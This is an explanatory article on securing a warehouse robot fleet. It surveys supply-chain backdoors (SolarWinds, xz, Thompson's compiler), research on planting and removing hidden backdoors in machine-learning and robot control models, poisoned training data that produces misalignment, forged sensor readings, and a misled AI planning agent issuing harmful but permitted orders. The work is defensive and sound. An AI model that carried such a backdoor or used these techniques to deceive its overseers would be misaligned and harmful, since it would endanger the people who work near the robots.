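If an unprotected message takes 0.5 milliseconds, DDS Security adds about 0.3 milliseconds, and both protections together add 1.6 milliseconds. Either delay fits easily within 20 milliseconds. But a robot's control depends on its slowest messages, which an average doesn't show, so builders should also record the longest delay on their own hardware.

DDS Security has weaknesses besides its late support for revocation and its acceptance of outdated permissions files. Private keys are usually stored in ordinary files, which are easy to copy. In widely used versions, programs send their permissions files unencrypted while connecting, so an eavesdropper can learn which topics exist. The permissions control which topics a program can use but not the values it sends, so a navigation program allowed to send speeds can send 9 metres a second. The receiving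 program has to enforce any speed limit.

DDS Security doesn't check what code a program is running either. An owner can add this check by having the certificate authority issue one-hour certificates only to robots that pass attestation. Some DDS software reads its certificate only at start-up, so the builder should test that a renewed certificate takes effect without a restart.

### A timing pattern in place of cryptography

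Gonzales and colleagues argue that encryption slows down small robots too much, and propose a check based on the timing of messages. They tried it on one TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, using ROS 2 without DDS Security. They also carried out four attacks:

| Attack | Effect on the robot | What detected it |
|---|---|---|
| False Wi-Fi disconnection messages | It lost its connection and left its path | A separate radio monitor |
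| Flood of ping requests | It turned late and too widely | A traffic threshold |
| Flood of half-open connections | It stopped repeatedly | A threshold on connections |
| Altered speed commands from a machine in the middle | It received false speeds | The timing check, and a monitor of network addresses |

The altered commands are the most dangerous because ordinary measures of network quality barely changed. To detect them, the controller adds a random, normally distributed delay to the interval before each command. The robot collects 250 intervals and calculates their kurtosis K, a measure of how often extreme values occur. K is 3 for a normal distribution, but a machine in the middle adds irregular delays that can move K away from 3, so the robot raises an alarm if K falls below 2 or rises above 4.5. The check detected all 20 attacks and raised one false alarm in 20 runs without an attack.

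This evidence is weaker than it looks because the check uses 250 intervals, which take 5 seconds at 50 commands a second. The check may react before all 250 come from the attacker, but a warehouse robot could travel up to 10 metres on false commands first. By contrast, a robot that checks authentication codes rejects the first altered command.

The published settings also can't be exactly what the robot used. The random delays have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the same as the interval between commands, so about 16% of the intervals would be negative and the controller would have to send a command before the previous one. If it sent those commands immediately, K would average about 2.76, just outside the range of 2.8 to 3.2 that the paper gives for normal traffic. Drawing a new delay whenever the interval was negative would bring K back to about 3. The paper doesn't mention either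 correction.

That range is too narrow in any case. Even when delays follow a normal distribution exactly, K varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 for 250 intervals, so only about half of clean measurements would fall between 2.8 and 3.2.

Twenty trials are also too few to establish "complete detection accuracy". A method that detects only 86% of attacks would still catch all 20 about one time in twenty. And if one clean measurement in 20 really triggers an alarm, a robot that takes a separate measurement every 5 seconds will raise 36 false alarms an hour.

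The most serious problem is that the robot checks only the shape of the distribution, which an attacker can match without knowing a secret. An attacker who releases altered commands at bell-curve intervals will produce a K near 3, and the researchers didn't test such an attacker. They also didn't measure DDS Security on their robot, so the experiment doesn't show that cryptography was too slow for it. The timing check may have some value as an extra alarm for robots that can't check authentication codes.

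### Gateways for older robots

Many such robots can instead have a gateway, a small computer that makes the checks on the robot's behalf. The gateway has its own TPM and certificate, connects to the fleet controller over mutual TLS, and passes approved commands to the robot in its old protocol. To install one, the builder should:

1. Connect the gateway to the robot by a short cable and mount it inside the robot's housing if there is room.
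2. Switch off the robot's own Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile connections, and block its unused ports. On the Vision 60, anyone who plugged a device into a network port received an address on the robot's internal network.
3. List the commands that the gateway may pass on, with limits for each value, and have it discard everything else.
4. Decide what the robot does if the gateway fails, because it has no other source of commands.

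A gateway that encrypts the old traffic but doesn't filter it can still let an attacker in. Unmanned Airspace's *US warns of software vulnerability* reports a CISA warning that anyone who could reach the MAVLink interface of PX4, an autopilot program for drones, could run system commands on the drone without cryptographic authentication. The Vision 60's protocol is based on MAVLink. A gateway that forwards every MAVLink message forwards those commands as well. The second version of MAVLink has optional message signatures, which the owner should turn on if the robot supports them.

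The attestation result describes the gateway, not the robot behind it. The fleet register should record that limit so that the decision point can give the robot lighter loads or keep it away from people. For gateways in the middle of a network, Gu and colleagues distinguish those that forward encrypted traffic unopened from those that decrypt it. A gateway that decrypts commands can also change them, so it needs the same attestation as the fleet controller, unless the commands carry authentication codes that only the controller and the robot can compute.

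### What a robot does when permission ends

A robot that loses permission may be halfway through lifting a load. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping midway can create risks of its own. The article recommends approved exit states, which define where and how a robot should end each action. It also separates loss of permission from a fault, since a movement can be perfectly safe and still be unauthorised. For the warehouse, the exits might be:

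| What the robot is doing | Approved exit | Danger of simply stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Driving along an aisle | Slow down and stop in the next marked bay | It blocks an escape route |
| Holding a load high up | Stop driving, lower the load and apply the brakes | The load may tip over |
| Gripping a part above a table | Keep the gripper closed and hold the arm still | Cutting the power may drop the part |
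| Crossing a ramp | Drive to level ground at walking pace | It may roll back |
| Walking on legs | Sit down slowly | It falls over |

The robot has to store these exits, signed by the owner, because it may have no connection when it needs them. Each exit needs limits on time, distance and speed. Without these limits, an attacker who can't send commands might still cause harm by cutting off permission and letting the robot finish a long manoeuvre.

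The robot also shouldn't start an exit every time a check fails. If it did, anyone could stop it by sending one message with a false authentication code. A graded response is safer:

- After one bad message, the robot discards the message, records it and carries on.
- After 100 milliseconds without a valid command, it begins to slow down.
- After a signed withdrawal of permission, or a longer silence, it starts the approved exit.

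A robot needs space for this. If it travels at speed v, takes a time t to react and brakes with deceleration a, it covers

d = vt + v²/(2a)

before it stops. At 2 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared, that is 2.2 metres. The owner should keep robots that need this much space further from people, or limit their speed.

The emergency stop must work independently of all these checks, so its button should act on a separate safety controller through its own wiring. After an emergency stop, the robot should wait for an operator to log in and open a new session, and it should never resume the old commands.

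### Trying one robot's credential on another

The tester needs two spare robots, 17 and 18, with their motors disabled, and should first confirm that both accept normal commands.

| What the tester does | What should happen | Likely fault if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Use robot 17's certificate to read robot 18's camera and send it a speed | The system refuses both and raises an alarm | The access policy covers the whole fleet, as Shark's did |
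| Log in as an operator and select a robot at another site | The server refuses | The server checks the login but not the robot, as DJI's did |
| Put a second computer at the controller's address, with a copy of its test certificate and key, and forward the real controller's evidence | The robot refuses to connect | Nothing ties the evidence to the key share |
| Send a recorded command again | The robot discards it | There is no counter |
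| Hold back all commands for two seconds, then deliver them in order | The robot slows down and rejects the old commands | The robot checks the order but not the delay |
| Have the real controller ask for 9 metres a second | The robot refuses | The robot checks the sender but not the limits |

Next, the tester moves one robot to a fenced area, enables its motors and gives it a test load. While the robot works, the tester withdraws its permission at random moments, as Gill-Lakhowal recommends, and compares each result with the approved exit. The log should show when the decision point withdrew permission, when the motors responded and which exit the robot used.

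Withdrawing permission at random moments can miss a short but dangerous phase. If lifting a load takes up 5% of a task, 20 random withdrawals will all miss it 36% of the time, and 59 are needed to bring that chance below 5%. The tester should therefore also withdraw permission during each lift, turn and ramp crossing. Finally, the tester disconnects the network while the robot is moving and immediately presses the emergency stop, which should work as it did before.

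## What signatures, inventories and attestation cannot show

If robot 17 passes every check so far, its owner knows who made the software and that nobody has changed it since. The checks don't show that the software is safe, because a maker can sign a dangerous program too.

Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* explains that a "Good signature" message from the signing program GPG proves only that some key produced a valid signature for that content. Someone still has to confirm whose key it is.

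### SolarWinds: a backdoor with a genuine signature

In 2020, intruders used SolarWinds' own build server to add a backdoor to Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. According to Pearce, in *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*, customers began receiving the altered software in March 2020, and the security company FireEye revealed the backdoor on 13 December. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the malware that inserted it:

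1. Once a second, the malware looked for the Microsoft program that compiles software and checked whether it was building Orion.
2. If so, the malware backed up one source file and replaced it with a version containing the backdoor. It first compared the original file's hash with an expected value, probably because a mismatched file could break the build and alert the developers.
3. The compiler read the altered file as usual. The intruders had switched off compiler warnings for their own lines, so nothing odd appeared in the build log.
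4. When the compiler finished, the malware put the original file back.

Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* concludes that intruders probably inserted their code before the signing stage, so SolarWinds signed almost 4,000 lines of malicious code with its genuine key. A developer who reviewed the source code before or after the build would have found nothing wrong. The intruders had apparently practised since October 2019 by adding empty pieces of code.

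A trial on a few machines might not have helped either, because the backdoor could wait up to two weeks before doing anything. But it then had to contact its operators, and FireEye found that it did so through outside servers over HTTP. Robots rarely need to reach more than a few addresses. If the warehouse's firewall blocks all other addresses and raises an alarm when something tries to reach them, the owner may discover a backdoor like this one without knowing anything about its code.

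### xz: a backdoor from a trusted maintainer

Lasse Collin maintained xz, a compression library found on most Linux systems, as an unpaid hobby. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about three years, while another account complained that releases were too slow. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases, so the attack on xz did not require breaking into a build server.

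The backdoor's machine code was hidden in test files in the public repository, but the script that extracted it during a build was only in the release archives, which Jia Tan made and signed for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. On some Linux distributions, the remote login program SSH indirectly loads xz's library. There, the backdoor replaced a function that SSH uses to check keys, so an attacker with a particular key could run commands on the machine.

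Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes finding the backdoor because SSH logins had become slow, with a failed login taking 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. Most distributions that had adopted the two affected versions used them only in pre-release editions. The backdoor installed itself only on computers with x86-64 processors, so it would not have affected a robot with an Arm-based Jetson, but it might have affected the fleet's servers.

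If SolarWinds' customers and xz's users had made every check described so far, the results would have been:

| Check | SolarWinds | xz |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid, from the real company | Valid, from a real maintainer |
| SBOM | Right product and version | Right library and version, which helps to find affected machines later |
| Provenance record | Right source and build server | Right archive and build server |
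| Attestation | Hashes match the maker's reference values | Hashes match the distribution's reference values |
| Second build from the same source on a clean machine | A different file | The same file, if both builds use the release archive |
| Second build from the public repository | Impossible, because the source isn't public | A different file |

*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes the check in the last row. Comparing the release archive directly with the repository would raise many false alarms, because maintainers often have good reasons to add manuals and generated scripts to their archives. These additions shouldn't change the finished program, so a Linux distribution can build xz once from each source and investigate if the results differ.

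This would have worked in 2024 because Jia Tan kept part of the attack out of the repository. If an attacker puts everything in the repository, the two builds will match, and someone has to find the malicious code by reading it. Robot makers can still build from the repository wherever possible, so that attackers can't hide code outside it.

### Ken Thompson's compiler

A second build is useful only if the compiler is sound. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained the problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker can hide a backdoor in a compiler like this:

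1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second rule, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both rules into the copy.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the result and restores the original source.

If the installed compiler is infected, anyone who uses it to rebuild the compiler from clean source gets another infected one. If a robot maker's two build servers both use the infected compiler, they will produce identical firmware images that contain the backdoor.

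David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code, and T a second compiler with a different origin. Write X(s) for the program that compiler X produces from s. The tester computes

A₁ = T(s)

A₂ = A₁(s)

and compares A₂ with A(s). A₁ and A may be very different files, because different compilers produced them. But if A is honest, both follow the instructions in s, so they should produce the same output when they compile the same source. A₂ and A(s) will then be identical. If A inserts hidden rules, A(s) will contain them and A₂ won't, unless T inserts the same ones.

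Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, in a 2009 doctoral thesis. The method requires the compiler's source and a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. The second compiler, T, can have faults as long as they don't affect the comparison. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

Another reply is to start with a program small enough to check by hand. Malka describes how developers use this program to build a simple assembler, use that to build a better one, and continue until they have a modern C compiler. The Guix project has reduced its starting program to 357 bytes. Few robot owners could use either method, but they can ask the maker where its compiler came from and whether anyone has checked it this way.

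### What mathematicians have proved about hidden backdoors in models

Reviewers can read source code, but nobody can predict everything a control model will do by reading its 7 billion parameters. A developer, or an intruder on the training machine, can train the model to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular object or phrase.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases no efficient test can find such a backdoor. They consider a classifier h, which gives each input the label +1 or −1. The attacker delivers an altered classifier h̃ and keeps a secret key. For any input x, the key makes it easy to find a very similar input x′ for which

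h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The paper has two main results, which differ in how much the tester can see:

| | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester can see | Only the classifier's answers | All the weights and the training data |
| Which models it covers | Any classifier | Two kinds of simple network with a random first layer |
| What it assumes | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden patterns in random data, are hard |
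| How the backdoor works | The model checks for a digital signature hidden in the input | The attacker replaces the random numbers in the first layer with numbers that only look random |
| Who can use it | Only someone with the key | Anyone who has seen how one input was changed |

The second result is more worrying because the attacker can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A buyer who demands proof that the developer trained the model correctly therefore also needs proof that the random numbers were genuine.

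Neither result shows that a robot's control model can contain a backdoor that someone inspecting its weights couldn't detect. The first doesn't hide the signature check from such a person. The second covers networks whose first layer keeps its random initial weights, while developers usually train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a "proof of concept" for this reason. They also suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned training data are probably detectable.

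### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can rewrite any network, at a similar size, so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged. Training the model a little further may therefore fail to remove a backdoor, though an owner who sees that the training has no effect should be suspicious.

The paper's remedy is to run the model on slightly noisy copies of an input and average the answers. This cancels triggers that are much smaller than the noise, but it offers little protection against a larger one, such as a red box in an aisle, and too much noise makes the model useless. In 2025, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed how to remove some backdoors without detecting them, but their method works only for tasks whose correct answers follow certain simple mathematical rules, and nobody knows of such a rule for lifting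 a parcel.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that a defender can learn to recognise the trigger of a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. If the attacker could train a model to recognise the trigger, the trigger is learnable, so the defender can learn it by repeating that training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct the trigger wherever the backdoor worked.

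Examples are hard to get because an owner who doesn't know that a backdoor exists has no pictures of its trigger, and may get the first one from an accident. Robots should therefore keep camera images from the few minutes before any fault. The argument also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly.

### Backdoors in robot control models

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in four control models by poisoning only 1% of the training demonstrations. The trigger was a 3D object whose texture, size and position they had optimised.

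In one test, a simulated arm controlled by a backdoored copy of the model OpenVLA-OFT had to pick up a bowl and put it on a plate, with the objects in various positions. The arm carried out the attacker's chosen movement 86.4% of the time when the trigger was present, and completed its normal task 95.2% of the time without it. A buyer who tested the model on ordinary scenes would probably accept it, and more tests without the trigger would not expose the backdoor.

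The result comes from a simulation, but similar attacks have worked on real arms. *AttackVLA* (2025) shows an arm opening its gripper mid-task and dropping a piece of fried chicken when the trigger appeared. In the paper's simulations, an earlier attack designed only to make the robot fail succeeded almost every time. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used phrases as triggers and chose how the robot would fail, for example by gripping an object slightly off-centre, which staff could easily mistake for poor calibration.

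Defences against backdoors are at an early stage. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) tests three detection methods on backdoors in SmolVLA, a model with 450 million parameters. The first, STRIP, blends an input with others and checks whether the model's answer hardly changes. The second checks for an unusual shift in the model's actions, and the third uses repeated triggers. The main measurements use 100 recorded camera frames and models whose training data was 20% poisoned, so they are weak evidence about a moving robot or an attacker who poisons only 1% of the data. The attacks also include a signal that suppresses the backdoor, so an accident investigator could find a model that behaves normally.

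*TrustVLA* (2026) proposes a defence for owners who can't retrain the model. It monitors the model's internal activity while the robot works, and can alter a camera image before the model uses it. The owner needs only a few normal recordings from the place where the robot will work. The defence is designed for triggers that occupy a small part of the image, such as a sticker or an object. If the trigger is a colour filter over the whole image, or part of the object the robot must handle, the defence is meant only to detect the problem and stop the robot safely.

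### Poisoned training data that looks harmless

In October 2026, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that the model acts against its developers' intentions.

The effect of a dataset can also depend on what developers mix with it. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models on poisoned examples that all included a particular instruction. Models trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before training. When the researchers added clean examples without the instruction, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16% when the instruction was present, but not otherwise. The clean examples apparently helped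 the models link the bad behaviour with the instruction.

The warehouse's owner might buy a set of demonstrations, test a model trained on it and find nothing wrong, then unknowingly create a backdoor by adding in-house recordings. The final test should therefore use a model trained on the combined data.

### Genuine messages about movements that never happened

Even sound software depends on its sensor data. *Seeing is Not Believing* describes an attack on a Franka robot arm running ROS 2 with its security extension switched on. The attacker first gets the owner to install a malicious package that needs no special privileges.

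The package changes one setting, the Linux environment variable LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load an extra library before a program's usual libraries. That library can change each message the program publishes before ROS 2 encrypts and authenticates it. The attacker steers the arm by replacing its commands. Meanwhile, a simulated arm performs the original task, and the library publishes the simulated joint positions as if they were real. Every message has a valid authentication code from the right program, even though the real arm never made the reported movements.

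The researchers repeated a pick-and-place task 100 times with the security extension and 100 times without it. Each time, the arm carried out unauthorised movements while the operator's screen showed the normal task. The attack delayed messages by less than 3 milliseconds and lost none of them. The researchers then ran it 100 times against each of four detectors:

| What the detector checks | Attacks missed |
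|---|---|
| Whether values stay within their normal range | 98% |
| Whether reported speeds match the changes in position | 100% |
| Whether the joints shake together as they would on a real arm | 95% |
| Whether the readings vary over time as a real arm's do | 87% |

If the four detectors' misses were independent, the four together would still miss 81% of attacks. The last detector looks more useful against a long attack. If it had an independent 13% chance of catching each task, it would have a 95% chance of raising an alarm within 22 tasks. But the paper gives no false alarm rate, so an owner can't tell whether the detector would be practical.

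In the attack, the researchers forged the final camera picture but not continuous live video. Attestation could detect the extra library if the robot measures libraries and the owner hasn't approved that package. If the owner has approved it, the library's hash will be among the reference values, so attestation won't flag it. Builders should clear LD_PRELOAD when they start a robot's programs, and should run packages from other sources under separate user accounts.

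The paper proposes moving the signing to a small secure chip next to the sensor. The chip would sign each reading together with a counter, so software on the robot's main computer could neither forge a reading nor reuse an old one. The researchers haven't tested this. It would need faster signing than a typical TPM provides, since the arm reports its joint positions 30 times a second. A message authentication code would be fast enough if the machine checking the readings shared a key with the sensor.

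A signed reading can still mislead the robot. If someone puts a large photograph of an empty aisle in front of the camera, the camera will sign an accurate image of the photograph. A second kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner that measures distance, makes this deception harder.

### Ordinary bugs and harmful instructions

Most robot accidents can happen without an attacker. Suppose the navigation program is set for a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared, but with a heavy load the robot manages only 1. At a speed of 2 metres per second, the program allows 1 metre for stopping and the robot needs 2. The bug is in the correctly signed program, so every robot in the fleet has it.

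Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property, is limited in the same way. A proof that the navigation program never reads the wrong part of memory doesn't cover the robot's braking distance. A proof about braking would still depend on someone entering the right figure for a loaded one.

A bug-free robot can still obey a harmful order. An operator with a valid login could send 20 robots to park in front of an emergency exit. Each command would come from an authorized person, go to robots that person may control and respect the speed limit. Underhill (2026), in *OT Security*, warns that attackers could do the same by misleading the AI agent that plans a robot's tasks, so that it orders legitimate actions in the wrong situation. The article cites no experiment, but the risk follows from letting an agent choose among permitted actions.

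The owner can reduce both risks by writing rules about results as well as commands. The decision point could reject any task that ends with a robot in front of an exit, whoever requests it. It could also require a second person to approve any order that moves more than ten robots at once. Nobody can list every harmful combination in advance, so these rules will have gaps too.

### Eight attacks and the checks that catch them

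This table shows what each step detects on its own when it works as designed. Physical attacks on attestation hardware, for example, could change an entry from "detects" to "misses". The last column covers checks on the sender, age and limits of each command.

| Attack | Identity and certificates | Signing | Inventories and build records | Attestation | Command checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies robot 17's storage to another robot | Prevents | Misses | Misses | Detects | Misses |
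| An intruder alters firmware on the update server | Misses | Prevents | Detects | Detects | Misses |
| An attacker replays a recorded command | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Prevents |
| Malware changes the software during the build, as at SolarWinds | Misses | Misses | Detects, if someone repeats the build on a clean machine | Misses | Misses |
| A trusted maintainer adds a backdoor, as in xz | Misses | Misses | Detects, if part of it is missing from the repository and someone builds from both | Misses | Misses |
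| A publisher signs a model with a hidden backdoor | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| A malicious package replaces sensor readings | Misses | Prevents, unless the owner approved the package | Misses | Detects, unless the owner approved the package | Misses |
| An authorised operator or a misled AI agent gives a harmful order | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Prevents, if the order breaks a limit |

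Other measures, starting with testing, have to cover the gaps. If N independent tests produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. After 3,000 successful tests, the rate could still be about one in a thousand. At that rate, the 200 robots, each doing 100 tasks a day, would fail about 20 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real work, so it doesn't cover failures caused by a trigger that only the attacker knows.

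Limits on speed and force reduce the harm whatever the cause. A loaded 300-kilogram robot has a kinetic energy (½mv²) of 600 joules at 2 metres a second and 37.5 joules at half a metre a second. With the same brakes and reaction time as before, its stopping distance falls from 2.2 metres at the higher speed to about 18 centimetres at the lower. The motor controllers should enforce these limits, because malware on the main computer could bypass limits set there.

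The safety controller behind the emergency stop button should also have its own distance sensor and direct control of the brakes. Suppose a robot's main computer gives a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours, and the safety controller fails to stop one in 10,000 of them. A fleet of 200 robots working around the clock would produce about five dangerous commands a day, but one would get through only about once every six years. This assumes the two computers fail independently. If the same build server and signing key supply software for both, one attack can disable both, so the safety controller should have its own keys and rarely be updated.

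Monitoring should include evidence that the robot can't alter. Ceiling cameras can show where a robot really is, and scales at the loading bay can confirm what it delivered. The owner should also investigate small changes in speed or network traffic, since a half-second delay led Freund to the xz backdoor.

To test the monitoring, the owner can sign a harmless program that contacts an unlisted address once a day and makes a robot report a position two metres from its real one. The program should run on only one robot, in a fenced area, without the monitoring staff's knowledge. Every signature and attestation check will pass, so the owner can measure how long it takes someone to notice.
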